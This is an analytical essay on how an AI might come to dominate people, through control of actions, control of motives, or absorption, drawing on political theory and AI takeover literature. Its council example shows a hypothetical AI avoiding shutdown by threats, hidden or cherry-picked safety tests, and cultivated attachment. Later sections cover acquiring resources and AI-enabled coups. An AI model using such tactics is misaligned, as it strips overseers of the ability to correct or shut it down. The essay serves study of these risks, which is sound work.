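# Control over actions and control over motives as routes to AI dominance

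## What it would mean for an AI to dominate

AI dominance is a hypothetical situation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system can get its way on important matters and stop others from changing that. An AI could achieve this by controlling the resources and force that limit what others can do, by changing what others want, or by absorbing them so that no separate agent remains. AI safety researchers study parts of this subject as "AI takeover", "loss of control" and "human disempowerment". Political theorists have studied some of the same questions about human rulers.

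The systems in question are AI agents, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI models that developers have connected to tools, such as a memory, a web browser and computer controls, so that they can plan and pursue goals with much less help from people. What an agent can do depends on three properties, which *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes. Autonomy is its ability to carry on without further instructions. Goal complexity is its ability to break a large aim into steps and adapt the plan over long periods. Its action space is what its tools let it do. For example, a system with a web browser can look up a bank's interest rates, and the same system with access to the bank's payment software can move money.

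An agent that could come to dominate would also need some understanding of power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) concentrates on systems that plan using a model of the world good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does not meet this condition because it models only the game.

None of this requires an AI to be conscious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that a corporation "wants" to maximise shareholder value, although it may feel nothing, and applies the same language to an AI whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Here, words like "want" and "motive" also describe a machine's goal-directed behaviour, without implying that it feels anything.

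### Power, takeover and disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales follows Carlsmith in defining power as, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of goals. Money is the obvious example, but technologies with many uses, such as computing and energy generation, also qualify. The definition explains why people expect AI agents to seek power. An agent that trades shares and an agent that looks for new drugs have little in common, but both could do more with a larger budget. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence.

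Bales points out that this defines "power-to", the capacity to get things done. Political theorists also speak of "power-over", the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do. One party can gain power-to without another losing power. In Bales's example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients, who are now healthy. If an AI found the cure instead, it would gain power without any human losing it. Confusing the two kinds of power leads to a bad argument: AI systems will gain power, whenever one party gains power another loses it, and therefore humans will lose power. The second premise holds for illegitimate power over others, since nobody can have that without someone being subject to it, but not for power-to.

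A takeover is therefore more than a gain in power. In Bales's usage it means that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so, and he thinks that writers on the subject have neglected the step from the seizure to the disempowerment. He separates three things that humans might lose:

- Domination is his term for illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the team, but with the players' consent and for their good, so the coach does not dominate them.
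- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social ties.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. People might live comfortably on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide everything about the larger civilisation there.

According to Bales, whether an AI's gain would bring any of these losses depends largely on the scope of its goals. A share-trading system might have the narrow goal of advising on one trade within the next minute. If it instead had the broad goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, it would have a reason to take resources that people need and to treat even slight human interference as a threat.

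Whether an AI would dominate people also depends on how capable it is. A weak AI cannot control people, while a very strong one would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human resistance, so it might not bother to control them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. An AI above that range could still ruin people by taking the resources they live on, without controlling them. Even inside the zone, force may be a poor choice, because humans can retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and trade may get an AI the same labour at less risk.

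Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than humans and pursue broad goals without limit. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the danger, suppose that both will happen, but Bales finds the existing arguments for those suppositions speculative.

A more sceptical reply is that an AI could want power without wanting enough of it to dominate humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that seeks a better position to reach its goals might want to save the whales. The argument for catastrophe also requires that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds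 that the leading arguments do not establish this. This is a serious objection to confident forecasts of takeover. It has less force against asking what dominance would look like, because a single agent with the wrong goals could be enough, and humans can also lose power when no AI is seeking it.

AI systems could come to dominate a military without anyone staging a coup or any AI scheming for power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes military leaders who compare AI systems with human operators, find the systems faster and potentially cheaper, and conclude that they should replace the operators. Refusing might even look irresponsible. As the systems take on more, operations become too opaque and complex for meaningful human oversight to be practical. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that small,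 steady improvements in AI could eventually disempower humans without any coordinated power-seeking, because machines would become the more competitive choice in almost every social role (abstract reproduced in the essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*). Bengio and colleagues call this kind of outcome passive loss of control, as distinct from active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves work to undermine oversight.

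Humans can lose power without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that become worse at their job because they are swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to steer their collective future, whether or not an AI seized it. Of Bales's three losses, disenfranchisement comes closest to this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment in itself, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They call disempowerment permanent when humanity has lost both its influence and any realistic means of restoring it, and they add that this could happen amid material prosperity. Some researchers apply the word to individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a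 chatbot user is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that an exchange with the chatbot distorts the user's view of reality or leads to value judgements and actions that are not authentically the user's own. This can happen to many people while humanity as a whole still steers its future.

### Dominance and the singleton

Dominance is a position that an AI holds, while disempowerment is a loss to humans, and either can occur without the other. An AI might dominate other AI systems without changing human government, or an army might lose control of a mix of separate AI systems, none of them dominant. Dominance also differs from Bales's domination because it does not depend on legitimacy. A benevolent AI that nobody could remove would still be dominant, and an AI can be dominant without using its position.

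The most complete form of dominance has a name of its own. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency would have, among others, two powers:

1. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
2. It can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

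A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a world whose inhabitants had all come to hold the same basic values. Bostrom adds that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable.

An AI could dominate without being a singleton, because dominance is always over particular parties and in particular matters, while a singleton is at the top of everything within reach. In one version of Bales's galactic scenario, AI systems leave Earth to humans because humans have weapons that could survive any attack and do enough damage in return. Suppose that one AI directs those systems. It dominates, because it decides the course of nearly all of civilisation and the humans cannot dislodge it. But it has not removed every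 threat, and it does not control Earth. An AI might also be beyond challenge in one country or industry and have rivals everywhere else.

### Three routes

An AI that controls actions gets others to do what it wants by removing their options or changing the penalties and rewards they face, without changing their motives. For example, an AI system might run a country's power grid and weapons. The government would like to shut it down, but trying would cause a blackout, and the army can no longer fire its weapons without the system's codes. The ministers give way, though they still want to shut it down. Political scientists call influence by force, threat or payment "hard power".

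An AI that controls motives changes what people want. Suppose a population has consulted the same AI adviser for years about money, marriage and how to vote, and has come to want to follow its advice. The adviser has no weapons and blocks nobody's choices. People could switch it off, but hardly anyone wants to. The nearest term in political science is soft power, which means influence by attraction. Similarly, Bales notes in a footnote that an AI could steer civilisation indirectly by shaping human preferences and beliefs. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

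In absorption, an AI replaces, rewrites or merges with another agent, which then no longer exists as a separate decision-maker. For example, an AI might break into the computers its rivals run on and overwrite those rivals with copies of itself. The computers would keep running, perhaps under the same company names, but the AI would have no rivals left there to threaten or persuade.

Work on human control and autonomy, though written for other purposes, supports separating the routes in this way. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control of actions interferes with achieving goals, control of motives interferes with setting them, and absorption removes the one who was doing both. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide personal autonomy into authenticity, which means having motives that are one's own, and agency, which means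 being able and free to act on one's choices. A person under the grid-and-weapons system has lost agency, while someone who has come to want whatever the adviser recommends may have lost authenticity and still feel perfectly free.

The target may be a person, an institution or another AI system. Chin and colleagues hold that anything that can set goals can be in control or lose control, including companies, governments and even loose research communities. Larger targets contain smaller ones, so an AI has more than one way to control them. If it needs a ministry to approve a project, it could threaten to cut off the ministry's data services, win over the few officials who decide, or become the automated system that makes the decision in their place.

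### Stability, reversibility and detectability

Three criteria are useful for comparing the routes. Stability is how well a form of control survives shocks, rivals and time. Reversibility is whether those under it, or someone acting for them, could still end it and restore what was lost. Detectability is whether anyone, inside or outside the arrangement, can notice the control in time to act on it.

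All three come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as ones in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on that distinction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises a scheme from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that has three bands. "Deviation" covers events that cause harm below the level of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that people could still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The scheme suits emergency planners. Its drawback for comparing routes to dominance is that it combines severity with permanence, when a mild and comfortable form of control might also be one that nobody ever undoes.

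The same form of control can score high on one criterion and low on another. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces only certain background conditions, such as basic security, and that people living under it would hardly notice in their daily lives. Its stability is very high, since by definition it can defeat any threat to its supremacy, but its detectability is close to zero.

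No single source compares all three routes on all three criteria. The comparison here draws on three literatures that developed separately: political theorists' work on power, philosophers' work on takeover, and safety researchers' work on loss of control. Rankings of the routes are inferences from these literatures unless attributed to a named author.

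## Changing options, beliefs or wants

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about what it means for one person or group to have power over another. Much of the argument concerns whether power can change what people want as well as what they do. They were writing about mayors, companies and states, but their distinctions also help describe what an AI system might do.

### From decisions to desires

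Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who orders passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them if they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them.

Dahl turned this into a measure. Let w be something that A does and x something that B might do. The amount of A's power is then:

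M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

One of Dahl's examples is a student named Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1%, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, and M is 0.98.

A fuller description of A's power would include its base (the resources A can draw on), the means by which A uses them, and its scope (which of B's actions A can affect). Dahl saw no satisfactory way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale. For example, he could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the local police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought any ranking of the two powers would be arbitrary. It would be just as hard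 to rank an AI that nearly always gets its way with five generals against one that slightly shifts the votes of millions.

Baumann and Cramer (2017) object in *Power, Soft or Deep?* that Dahl's definition covers too much. If A asks B the time, B will say something that B would not otherwise have said, yet A has no power over B. They define power over others as the ability to get them to cooperate, or at least to stop them from interfering, even if they were unwilling at first.

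For *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Dahl also recorded whose preferences won when people openly disagreed about a decision. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. A year later, in *Two Faces of Power*, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that this method missed disputes that never reached the point of decision. Powerful groups can keep a matter from coming up, for example by censorship, by manipulating procedure or by refusing some people a hearing. Stone (2006) notes that Bachrach and Baratz sided neither with those who believed in a ruling elite nor with pluralists such as Dahl.

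An AI system that drafts a council's agenda could block debate on its own replacement by never scheduling it. Councillors who wanted to replace the system would still want to. Baumann and Cramer note that blocking a discussion does not change the preferences of those who would have taken part. Keeping a matter off the agenda is therefore a way of controlling actions.

Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power can also prevent grievances from forming. Dahl had looked for open conflict, and Bachrach and Baratz for grievances that people had no chance to voice. Lukes called getting others to have the desires one wants them to have "the supreme exercise of power". People may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, because it seems natural to them, or because they think God ordained it. Lukes later added that the powerful need not intend any of this and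 may not notice it.

Baumann and Cramer observe that Lukes conflates shaping beliefs with shaping preferences. A tenant farmer who wrongly thinks that nobody could ever remove the landlord has a false belief. A farmer who wants the landlord to rule has a preference, and might keep it after learning that the landlord could be removed. If the landlord caused these attitudes, the landlord deceived the first farmer and controlled the second farmer's motives.

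Dahl's definition covers all of this because it does not mention what B wants. Jones might read the book because of a threat, a lie about its contents or a newly acquired taste for economic history, and M could be 0.98 in each case. Dahl's critics added a list of places to look for power when there is no open conflict.

### Hard, soft and sharp power

In *The Anatomy of Power* (1983), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith classified power by how it wins submission. "Condign" power makes refusal painful, "compensatory" power buys submission, and "conditioned" power wins it by persuasion. He thought that, over history, the exercise of power had broadly shifted from force towards payment and then towards persuasion.

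The political scientist Joseph Nye drew a similar distinction between the ways states get what they want. In *Soft Power*, Nye (2005) traces hard power to a country's military or economic might, and soft power to the appeal of its culture, ideals and policies. Hard power covers both condign and compensatory power in Galbraith's scheme. In *Whatever happened to soft power*, an article for The Strategist, Nye recalled that he first wrote about the idea in 1990 to correct a deficiency in how analysts thought about power.

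Soft power is only a rough match for control of motives. Nye's fullest definition includes setting agendas, persuading and attracting, and Baumann and Cramer find that much of this does not change people's preferences. They distinguish preferences, which are fairly stable rankings of outcomes, from goals, which also depend on circumstances. Someone may prefer to walk when it is sunny and to read when it rains. If it starts to rain, their goal changes but their preferences don't. Similarly, people who move to the United States for prosperity may find the country attractive, but they already wanted prosperity.

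Lukes found soft power a blunt concept because it covers both winning people over by strengthening their own judgement and winning them over by bypassing it. A doctor who explains a treatment and a cult leader who recruits a lonely teenager both get another person to want what they themselves want. Baumann and Cramer would not count the doctor's explanation as power over the patient, because following a good argument takes as much ability as giving one.

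In her 2005 article *Why "Soft Power" Isn't So Soft*, the international relations scholar Janice Bially Mattern argues that attraction in world politics comes from "representational force", a coercive use of language, rather than arising naturally or through persuasive argument. Her example is President George W. Bush's statement that other countries were either with the United States or with the terrorists. A government that hesitated risked being seen as evil, though it did not face an invasion or an embargo. She concludes that soft power is a continuation of hard power by other means. *Traversing the soft/hard power binary*, an article about the territorial dispute between China and Japan, goes further and argues that neither kind of power can exist without the other.

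Bially Mattern is right that a speaker's words alone do not show which kind of power the speaker is using. If a government joined Bush's coalition only to avoid the label, he had attached a penalty to staying out, which is control of actions. If its leaders came to see themselves as America's natural allies and wanted to fight alongside it, he had changed their motives. The same speech could affect one government in the first way and another in the second, but the two effects would still be different.

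"Sharp power" is a term for manipulation that does not fit Nye's two categories. The National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, popularised it in 2017 to describe how authoritarian governments influence democracies by distorting the information that reaches their citizens. Such a government need not use force or try to make itself attractive. Russian authorities, for example, put more effort into making democracy look bad than into making Russia look good. Sharp power is mostly deception, though it can also include control over actions, as when the Chinese government suppresses its critics abroad.

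Bahrami (2025) applies Lukes and Nye to AI, arguing that it could help influential people spread "dominant narratives", stories that make an unequal arrangement seem natural. According to Bahrami, such stories work well for setting agendas and shaping desires but less well where coercion, material incentives or control of resources decide the outcome. If so, an AI that was good at storytelling would still need another way to deal with an opponent who had already decided to shut it down.

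### How can anyone tell whose wants they are?

Lukes's theory has a well-known difficulty. An observer can see that someone is overriding people's wishes when they resist, but needs other evidence to say that power produced their contentment. Lukes appealed to people's real interests, meaning what they would choose under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power. Baumann and Cramer object that this is circular. We would need to know what someone would choose free of A's power to find out whether A has shaped their preferences, but we would already need to know whether A had shaped those preferences to recognise a choice as free of A's power.

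Quiet obedience can also have other explanations. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and other harsh forms of rule, argued that people at the bottom often feign consent in public and express their dissent among themselves. In that case their wants haven't been changed. Others may have scaled down their wants to fit what seemed possible, without anyone trying to make them. Michel Foucault's work suggests a deeper problem. If power forms people's characters from the beginning, they may have no original wants for it to distort.

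Researchers can compare routes to dominance without a theory of real interests, because dominance need not harm anyone. They only need to ask whether people would want something different if the AI had behaved differently. This is Dahl's comparison, applied to wants instead of actions. Suppose a government draws lots to decide which districts get an AI adviser first, and some years later people in those districts are much keener than others to keep the adviser in charge of public services. The adviser has then probably changed their beliefs or their wants. Researchers could try to separate the two by giving everyone the same facts and seeing whether the gap closes. They already run small experiments of this general kind to test whether chatbots can persuade people.

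Showing that an AI caused a want is not quite enough, because every want has causes. Baumann and Cramer point out that people who live in high mountains are more likely to enjoy skiing, and no one would call that domination by the mountains. They describe four channels through which one agent can shape another's preferences:

- The ecological channel runs through a person's surroundings. A firm, for instance, can arrange its workplace so that certain ambitions grow there.
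- The attitudinal channel runs through beliefs, emotions and self-confidence. Leaders of cults find it easier to shape the will of followers who have little confidence in themselves.
- The interpretational channel exists because people's preferences are often vague until they put them into words. A woman who feels like going to the theatre may not have settled whether she wants to see the lead actor or just wants company, and someone who suggests an explanation can help to settle it.
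- The normative channel runs through people's views about what they ought to want. An employer who spreads a strict work ethic may change how much its staff want to work.

On this account, this kind of influence becomes power when it is one-sided and can secure the cooperation of people who were unwilling at first, even against their "rational freedom". An AI adviser with millions of users could work through all four channels at once, and almost no individual user could influence it in return.

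The term "rational freedom" leaves part of the old problem unsolved, because somebody still has to judge which influences respect a person's reason. One possible test is whether people still endorse a want after learning how they came by it. A man who learns that a chatbot flattered him into wanting to keep his subscription, for example, may cancel it. But the test fails when control is very thorough, because an AI that had also shaped his opinion of flattery could get him to endorse the want anyway. The critics of Lukes are therefore right about the hardest cases, where an observer has no comparison group and no record of what the AI did. If the observer has either one, the claim that an AI changed someone's wants is an ordinary claim about cause and effect.

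### The council example

Decision theory offers a simple model that makes the line between the routes more exact. An agent has several options and does not know which of several possible states the world is in. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total, which is the option's expected value:

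EV(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(o(a, s))

Here a is an option, s is a state of the world, p(s) is the probability the agent gives to that state, o(a, s) is the outcome of choosing a in that state, and u is the value the agent places on the outcome.

Someone can try to change the agent's choice in four ways. The first two, removing an option and changing its outcome, are control of actions. The third, changing p by giving the agent false beliefs, is deception. The fourth, changing u, is control of motives. Absorption does not appear in the formula, because it removes the agent whose choice the formula describes.

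Suppose that a city council must either shut down an AI system or keep it. Shutting it down is worth 10 if the system is dangerous and 2 if it is safe. Keeping it is worth 0 if it is dangerous and 8 if it is safe. The council thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is dangerous, so the expected values are:

- Shut down: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8
- Keep: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.2

The council will shut the system down unless something changes. The system could threaten to do damage worth 5 if the council goes ahead. It could hide bad test results, so that the council puts the chance of danger at only 30%. Or it could spend months making itself agreeable, until the councillors care about its survival for its own sake, which adds 5 to the value of keeping it whether or not it is dangerous.

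| What the AI does | Shut down | Keep | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 3.2 | – |
| Makes a threat costing 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | Removing the threat or protecting the city from it |
| Lowers the believed chance of danger to 30% | 4.4 | 5.6 | Showing the council the missing evidence |
| Creates an attachment worth 5 | 6.8 | 8.2 | Changing what the councillors value |

All three interventions lead the council to keep the system. They get the same score on Dahl's measure, which compares only what the council does with what it would have done without the intervention. Someone who read the minutes of the vote could not tell them apart.

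But each council needs a different remedy. Engineers who protected the city from the threatened damage would free the threatened council to act. They would make no difference to the deceived council, which is not held back by fear. An honest auditor could bring the deceived council's estimate back to 60%, and the council would then shut the system down. The threatened and attached councils already believe that the chance is 60%, so the auditor would have nothing new to tell them. Only a change in values would undo the attachment, and the attached councillors may not want to change.

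A remedy can sometimes change the vote without undoing the control. If the attached councillors expected a reward worth 2 for shutting the system down, the value of that option would rise to 8.8 and they would choose it, but they would be as attached as before. Strong enough new evidence of danger could also outweigh the attachment. Without interference, the council shuts the system down whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 37.5%. An attachment worth 5 raises that threshold to 68.75%. With an attachment worth more than 10, the council would keep the system even if it were certain of the danger.

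In the model, the councillors have definite values before anyone influences them, but in practice they often will not. If they had never considered whether an AI's survival matters for its own sake, the system would be giving them a first opinion rather than reversing an existing one. This kind of influence is harder to recognise, and the councillors would have no earlier opinion to go back to.

*The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) argues that AI adds a fourth "face of power" to those described by Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes. A system that forecasts events can act before anyone knows there is a decision to make. It may determine which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen, or which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue. This changes the speed and timing of power, but it does not require a fifth place to intervene in the model, because the order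 of a queue affects which options people consider and what they believe about them. An AI that arranged these things before the council met would still be controlling actions or deceiving people, but earlier than usual.

### Hard cases

A bribe controls a person's actions rather than their motives, even though the person is often happy to comply. Nye likewise puts payments under hard power. If the AI offered the councillors a payment worth 5 to keep it, keeping it would be worth 8.2 to them and shutting it down 6.8, the same totals as with the attachment. But the councillors would value money just as they did before, and the AI would have changed only what they get for keeping it. If the payments stopped, keeping the system would be worth 3.2 again and they would shut it down. Ordinary trade works the same way, so controlling someone's action need not be sinister, and it rarely amounts to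 dominance.

A bluff is both a threat and a deception. Suppose the AI cannot do any damage but convinces the council that there is a 50% chance it will do damage worth 10. The expected damage is 5, as before. Either protecting the city or telling the council the truth would free the council.

Addiction can combine control over motives with control over actions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it, and Baumann and Cramer give the example of someone who wants a cigarette but would prefer not to want it. Whoever creates a craving changes a motive, even if the addict hates the result. A supplier can then control the addict's actions by threatening to withhold the supply. An AI companion might make a lonely user dependent on its company and then offer that company only on certain conditions. A rival service could end the companion's control over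 the user's actions, but the dependence would remain.

Someone can deceive people by selecting which true information to give them. Suppose a dangerous system passes any given safety test half the time, a safe system passes nine times in ten, and the tests are independent. The council starts with a 60% chance of danger and then hears that the system has passed two tests. If these were the only tests, the chance of danger would fall to about 32%, low enough for the council to keep the system. But suppose the AI ran ten tests and reported only two of the passes. Almost any system, dangerous or safe, would pass at least two tests out of ten, so the report contains almost no information and the chance should stay close to 60%. Both results are genuine, but the council has a false belief about how the AI chose them.

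Selecting what people hear is deception when it leads them to a conclusion that the full record would not support, because the AI then gets its way through a false belief. Selection alone is not deception, since even a fair summary leaves things out. Over a long enough time, selected information can also change what people want. Children who heard only about the good things an AI system did might grow up loving it, and might still love it after reading the full record.

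People can keep complying with a threat after it has been withdrawn. Suppose the AI threatens the council every year and the council always gives in, and then the AI drops the threat but the council still keeps the system running. The councillors may not know that the threat has gone. In Jeremy Bentham's ideal prison, inmates behave well because someone might be watching them, so an empty watchtower works as long as they think it may be occupied. Alternatively, shutting the system down may have dropped off the agenda, so that nobody considers it any more. Or the councillors may have come to like the arrangement, in which case control of their actions has become control of their motives without any visible change in behaviour. To find out whether they like it, someone would have to tell them that the threat was gone, put shutdown back on the agenda and see how they voted.

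### Limits or values for AI systems

The same distinction applies when people try to control AI. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) bases his account of the alignment problem on the claims that superintelligent AI agents might become powerful enough to have the option of permanently disempowering humanity, and that they might be motivated to take it. He asks his audience to judge these claims separately, because someone who thinks AI will never be that powerful can still agree that relying on its good intentions would be frightening if it were.

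Technical safety work divides along similar lines. Developers can restrict an AI's options and monitor what it does, or they can try to shape how it evaluates those options, which is the subject of Carlsmith's talk. Compared with the council example, the AI is now the one choosing. Cutting its access to a power grid removes an option, penalizing misconduct changes the outcomes, and training it to care about people changes its values.

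The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether future robots obey a shared law than about whether they share human values. If you had to move to another country, he wrote, you would look for a place where you could prosper and where others would not rob or kill you, rather than choose by how its inhabitants answer survey questions about their values. Robots that kept the law and traded for what they wanted could be good neighbours, whatever their values. Hanson thought this would hold even when robots were vastly more capable than people. Humans would then be like retirees living abroad, with few skills to sell but with property of their own. They could be comfortable as long as the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as among themselves.

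Another advantage of law is that outsiders can check whether an AI is following it. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers their breaks, but it would be nearly impossible to tell whether all the company's decisions served everyone's values as well as they could have. Most people will have no part in building any AI, so they will have to judge AI systems from the outside.

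Law mostly controls actions, and only while someone can enforce it. Humans can punish a weak AI for theft, but if an AI were stronger than every court and army, its respect for human property would depend on its values. Hanson answers that robots would need the law among themselves. This is most convincing if there are many robots of similar strength, since a singleton would have no rivals to need protection from. Even then, the robots might agree on a law that protected them and left humans out. The case for relying on law is therefore strongest if AI improves gradually and no single system outgrows the rest of society. If one system could quickly take control of everything, its makers would have to get its values right beforehand.

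## Control through resources and force

An AI that no court or army could force to obey the law would have to control much of the physical world, but it would not have to change what anyone wanted.

Six resources matter most: computing power, money, energy, factories, weapons and communications. Computing power is the one an AI cannot do without, since it needs chips to run. With more chips, it can run more copies of itself or run them faster. Communications let the copies work together and let the AI send orders and threats to people far away.

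### Turning one resource into another

An AI would not have to start with all six, because it could use one to get another. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. An AI with money but no robots could pay a workshop to make a part. At present, though, it would need a person's help with almost every such exchange.

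| Conversion | How an AI might do it | Whose cooperation it needs now |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power into money | Selling its work or trading | Customers, banks and the firm that runs the servers |
| Money into computing power | Renting servers or buying chips | Cloud companies, chipmakers and technicians |
| Money into energy | Buying electricity or paying for a power station | Utilities, builders and grid operators |
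| Money and energy into factories | Ordering buildings and machine tools | Landowners, builders and equipment makers |
| Factories into weapons | Changing what a production line makes | Engineers, assembly workers and parts suppliers |
| Weapons into obedience | Threatening or attacking | Officers, soldiers and mechanics |
| Communications into obedience | Threatening to cut off banks or hospitals | Engineers who keep the networks running |

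People who supply an AI with goods or services could in principle refuse, but only if they knew what they were part of. A machinist who fills an order for drone motors may not know who placed it. An AI could therefore buy ordinary things, such as server time, more easily than missiles.

Theft needs less cooperation than trade. A hacker can enter a badly protected server without anyone's consent, but the server is still in somebody's building, and the owner can unplug it.

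### Hume on force and opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why a few people find it so easy to govern many. His answer has three steps:

1. The governed far outnumber those who govern them.
2. Force is therefore always on the side of the governed.
3. Rulers therefore have nothing to support them except opinion.

Hume applied this to tyrannies as well as free governments. A Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

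Hume meant three beliefs by "opinion": that the government benefits the public, that the rulers have a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. He knew that people also obey out of fear or for a reward, but he thought these motives could not support a government by themselves. A tyrant's own strength reaches "but a small way". Any further power depends on what people think of him, or on what each supposes the others think. Rewards also depend on opinion, since people look to a man for favours of state only if they expect him to hold office.

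If Hume is right, control of actions always depends on somebody's beliefs or wants. A farmer who pays a tax at sword point may not accept the emperor's right to it, but the soldier must be willing to force him to pay.

Hume also denied that wealth turns into political power by itself. A class can own much of a country for centuries without governing it, because the public would not accept its claim to rule. But if the constitution gives that class even a small share of power, it can gradually expand that share, as the House of Commons did in England. By the same reasoning, an AI with a large fortune and no legal standing might find it hard to turn money into authority, while one that already ran part of a tax office could gradually expand the authority it had.

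Machines that can fight, police and work would undermine the first two steps of Hume's argument. A ruler with enough of them would no longer be outnumbered, and whoever commanded the machines would have force on their side. Opinion might still help such a ruler, but it would no longer be the ruler's only possible support. Hume was writing about people, so extending his argument to AI is an inference.

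However, a human ruler whose robot soldiers had aims of their own would depend on them as Roman emperors depended on the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard that murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and sold his office to the highest bidder. An AI that fought with copies of itself, or with simple drones that had no aims, would come closer to escaping Hume's conclusion.

### Coups with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. Like Hume, it starts from the observation that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." It considers future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers.

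Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could build an AI workforce that obeys one person. They imagine a country that is rushing to replace soldiers with robots because a rival is doing the same. The head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief, so the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this stage, but when the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

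Governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap, loyal AI officials, a leader could watch far more people and enforce neglected laws against opponents, and no official would refuse or talk to a journalist. Strikes would also become ineffective if AI could do the strikers' jobs. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A regime with sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who would not cooperate.

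Money could have a similar effect. Governments funded by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable to their citizens than those funded by taxes. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a state with huge revenues from AI companies might likewise have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

The rest of the argument concerns exclusive access to advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large a workforce one company might control by 2030, if its AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. The company might have about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so:

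- Fewest copies: 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million
- Most copies: 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

An AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker does about 1,800. That makes the copies equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. At the low end of the range, the company would have the equivalent of a quarter of that workforce, though it could assign all of it to weapons. The claim that the company would outwork the world by orders of magnitude holds only if the number is higher in the range, which Davidson and colleagues consider more plausible, or if the AI workers are much better than human ones. Even then, the company would have to build and test what its AI designed.

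They describe four ways to turn such advantages into military control. A leader could exploit a chain of command that gives one person too much authority over robots. Someone could have hidden loyalties built into military AI, or hack into robots that the army already uses. Or a company could build its own force. In their example of the last, a company automates its own research, then replaces all its employees, and acquires a vast number of factories and versatile robots. The government, worried about a monopoly, moves to split the company. Its chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones, which attack key officials and then patrol the capital. Today, building a private army takes many people a long time, and somebody would notice. Full automation would make it faster and easier to hide.

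### Why a tenth of an army can be enough

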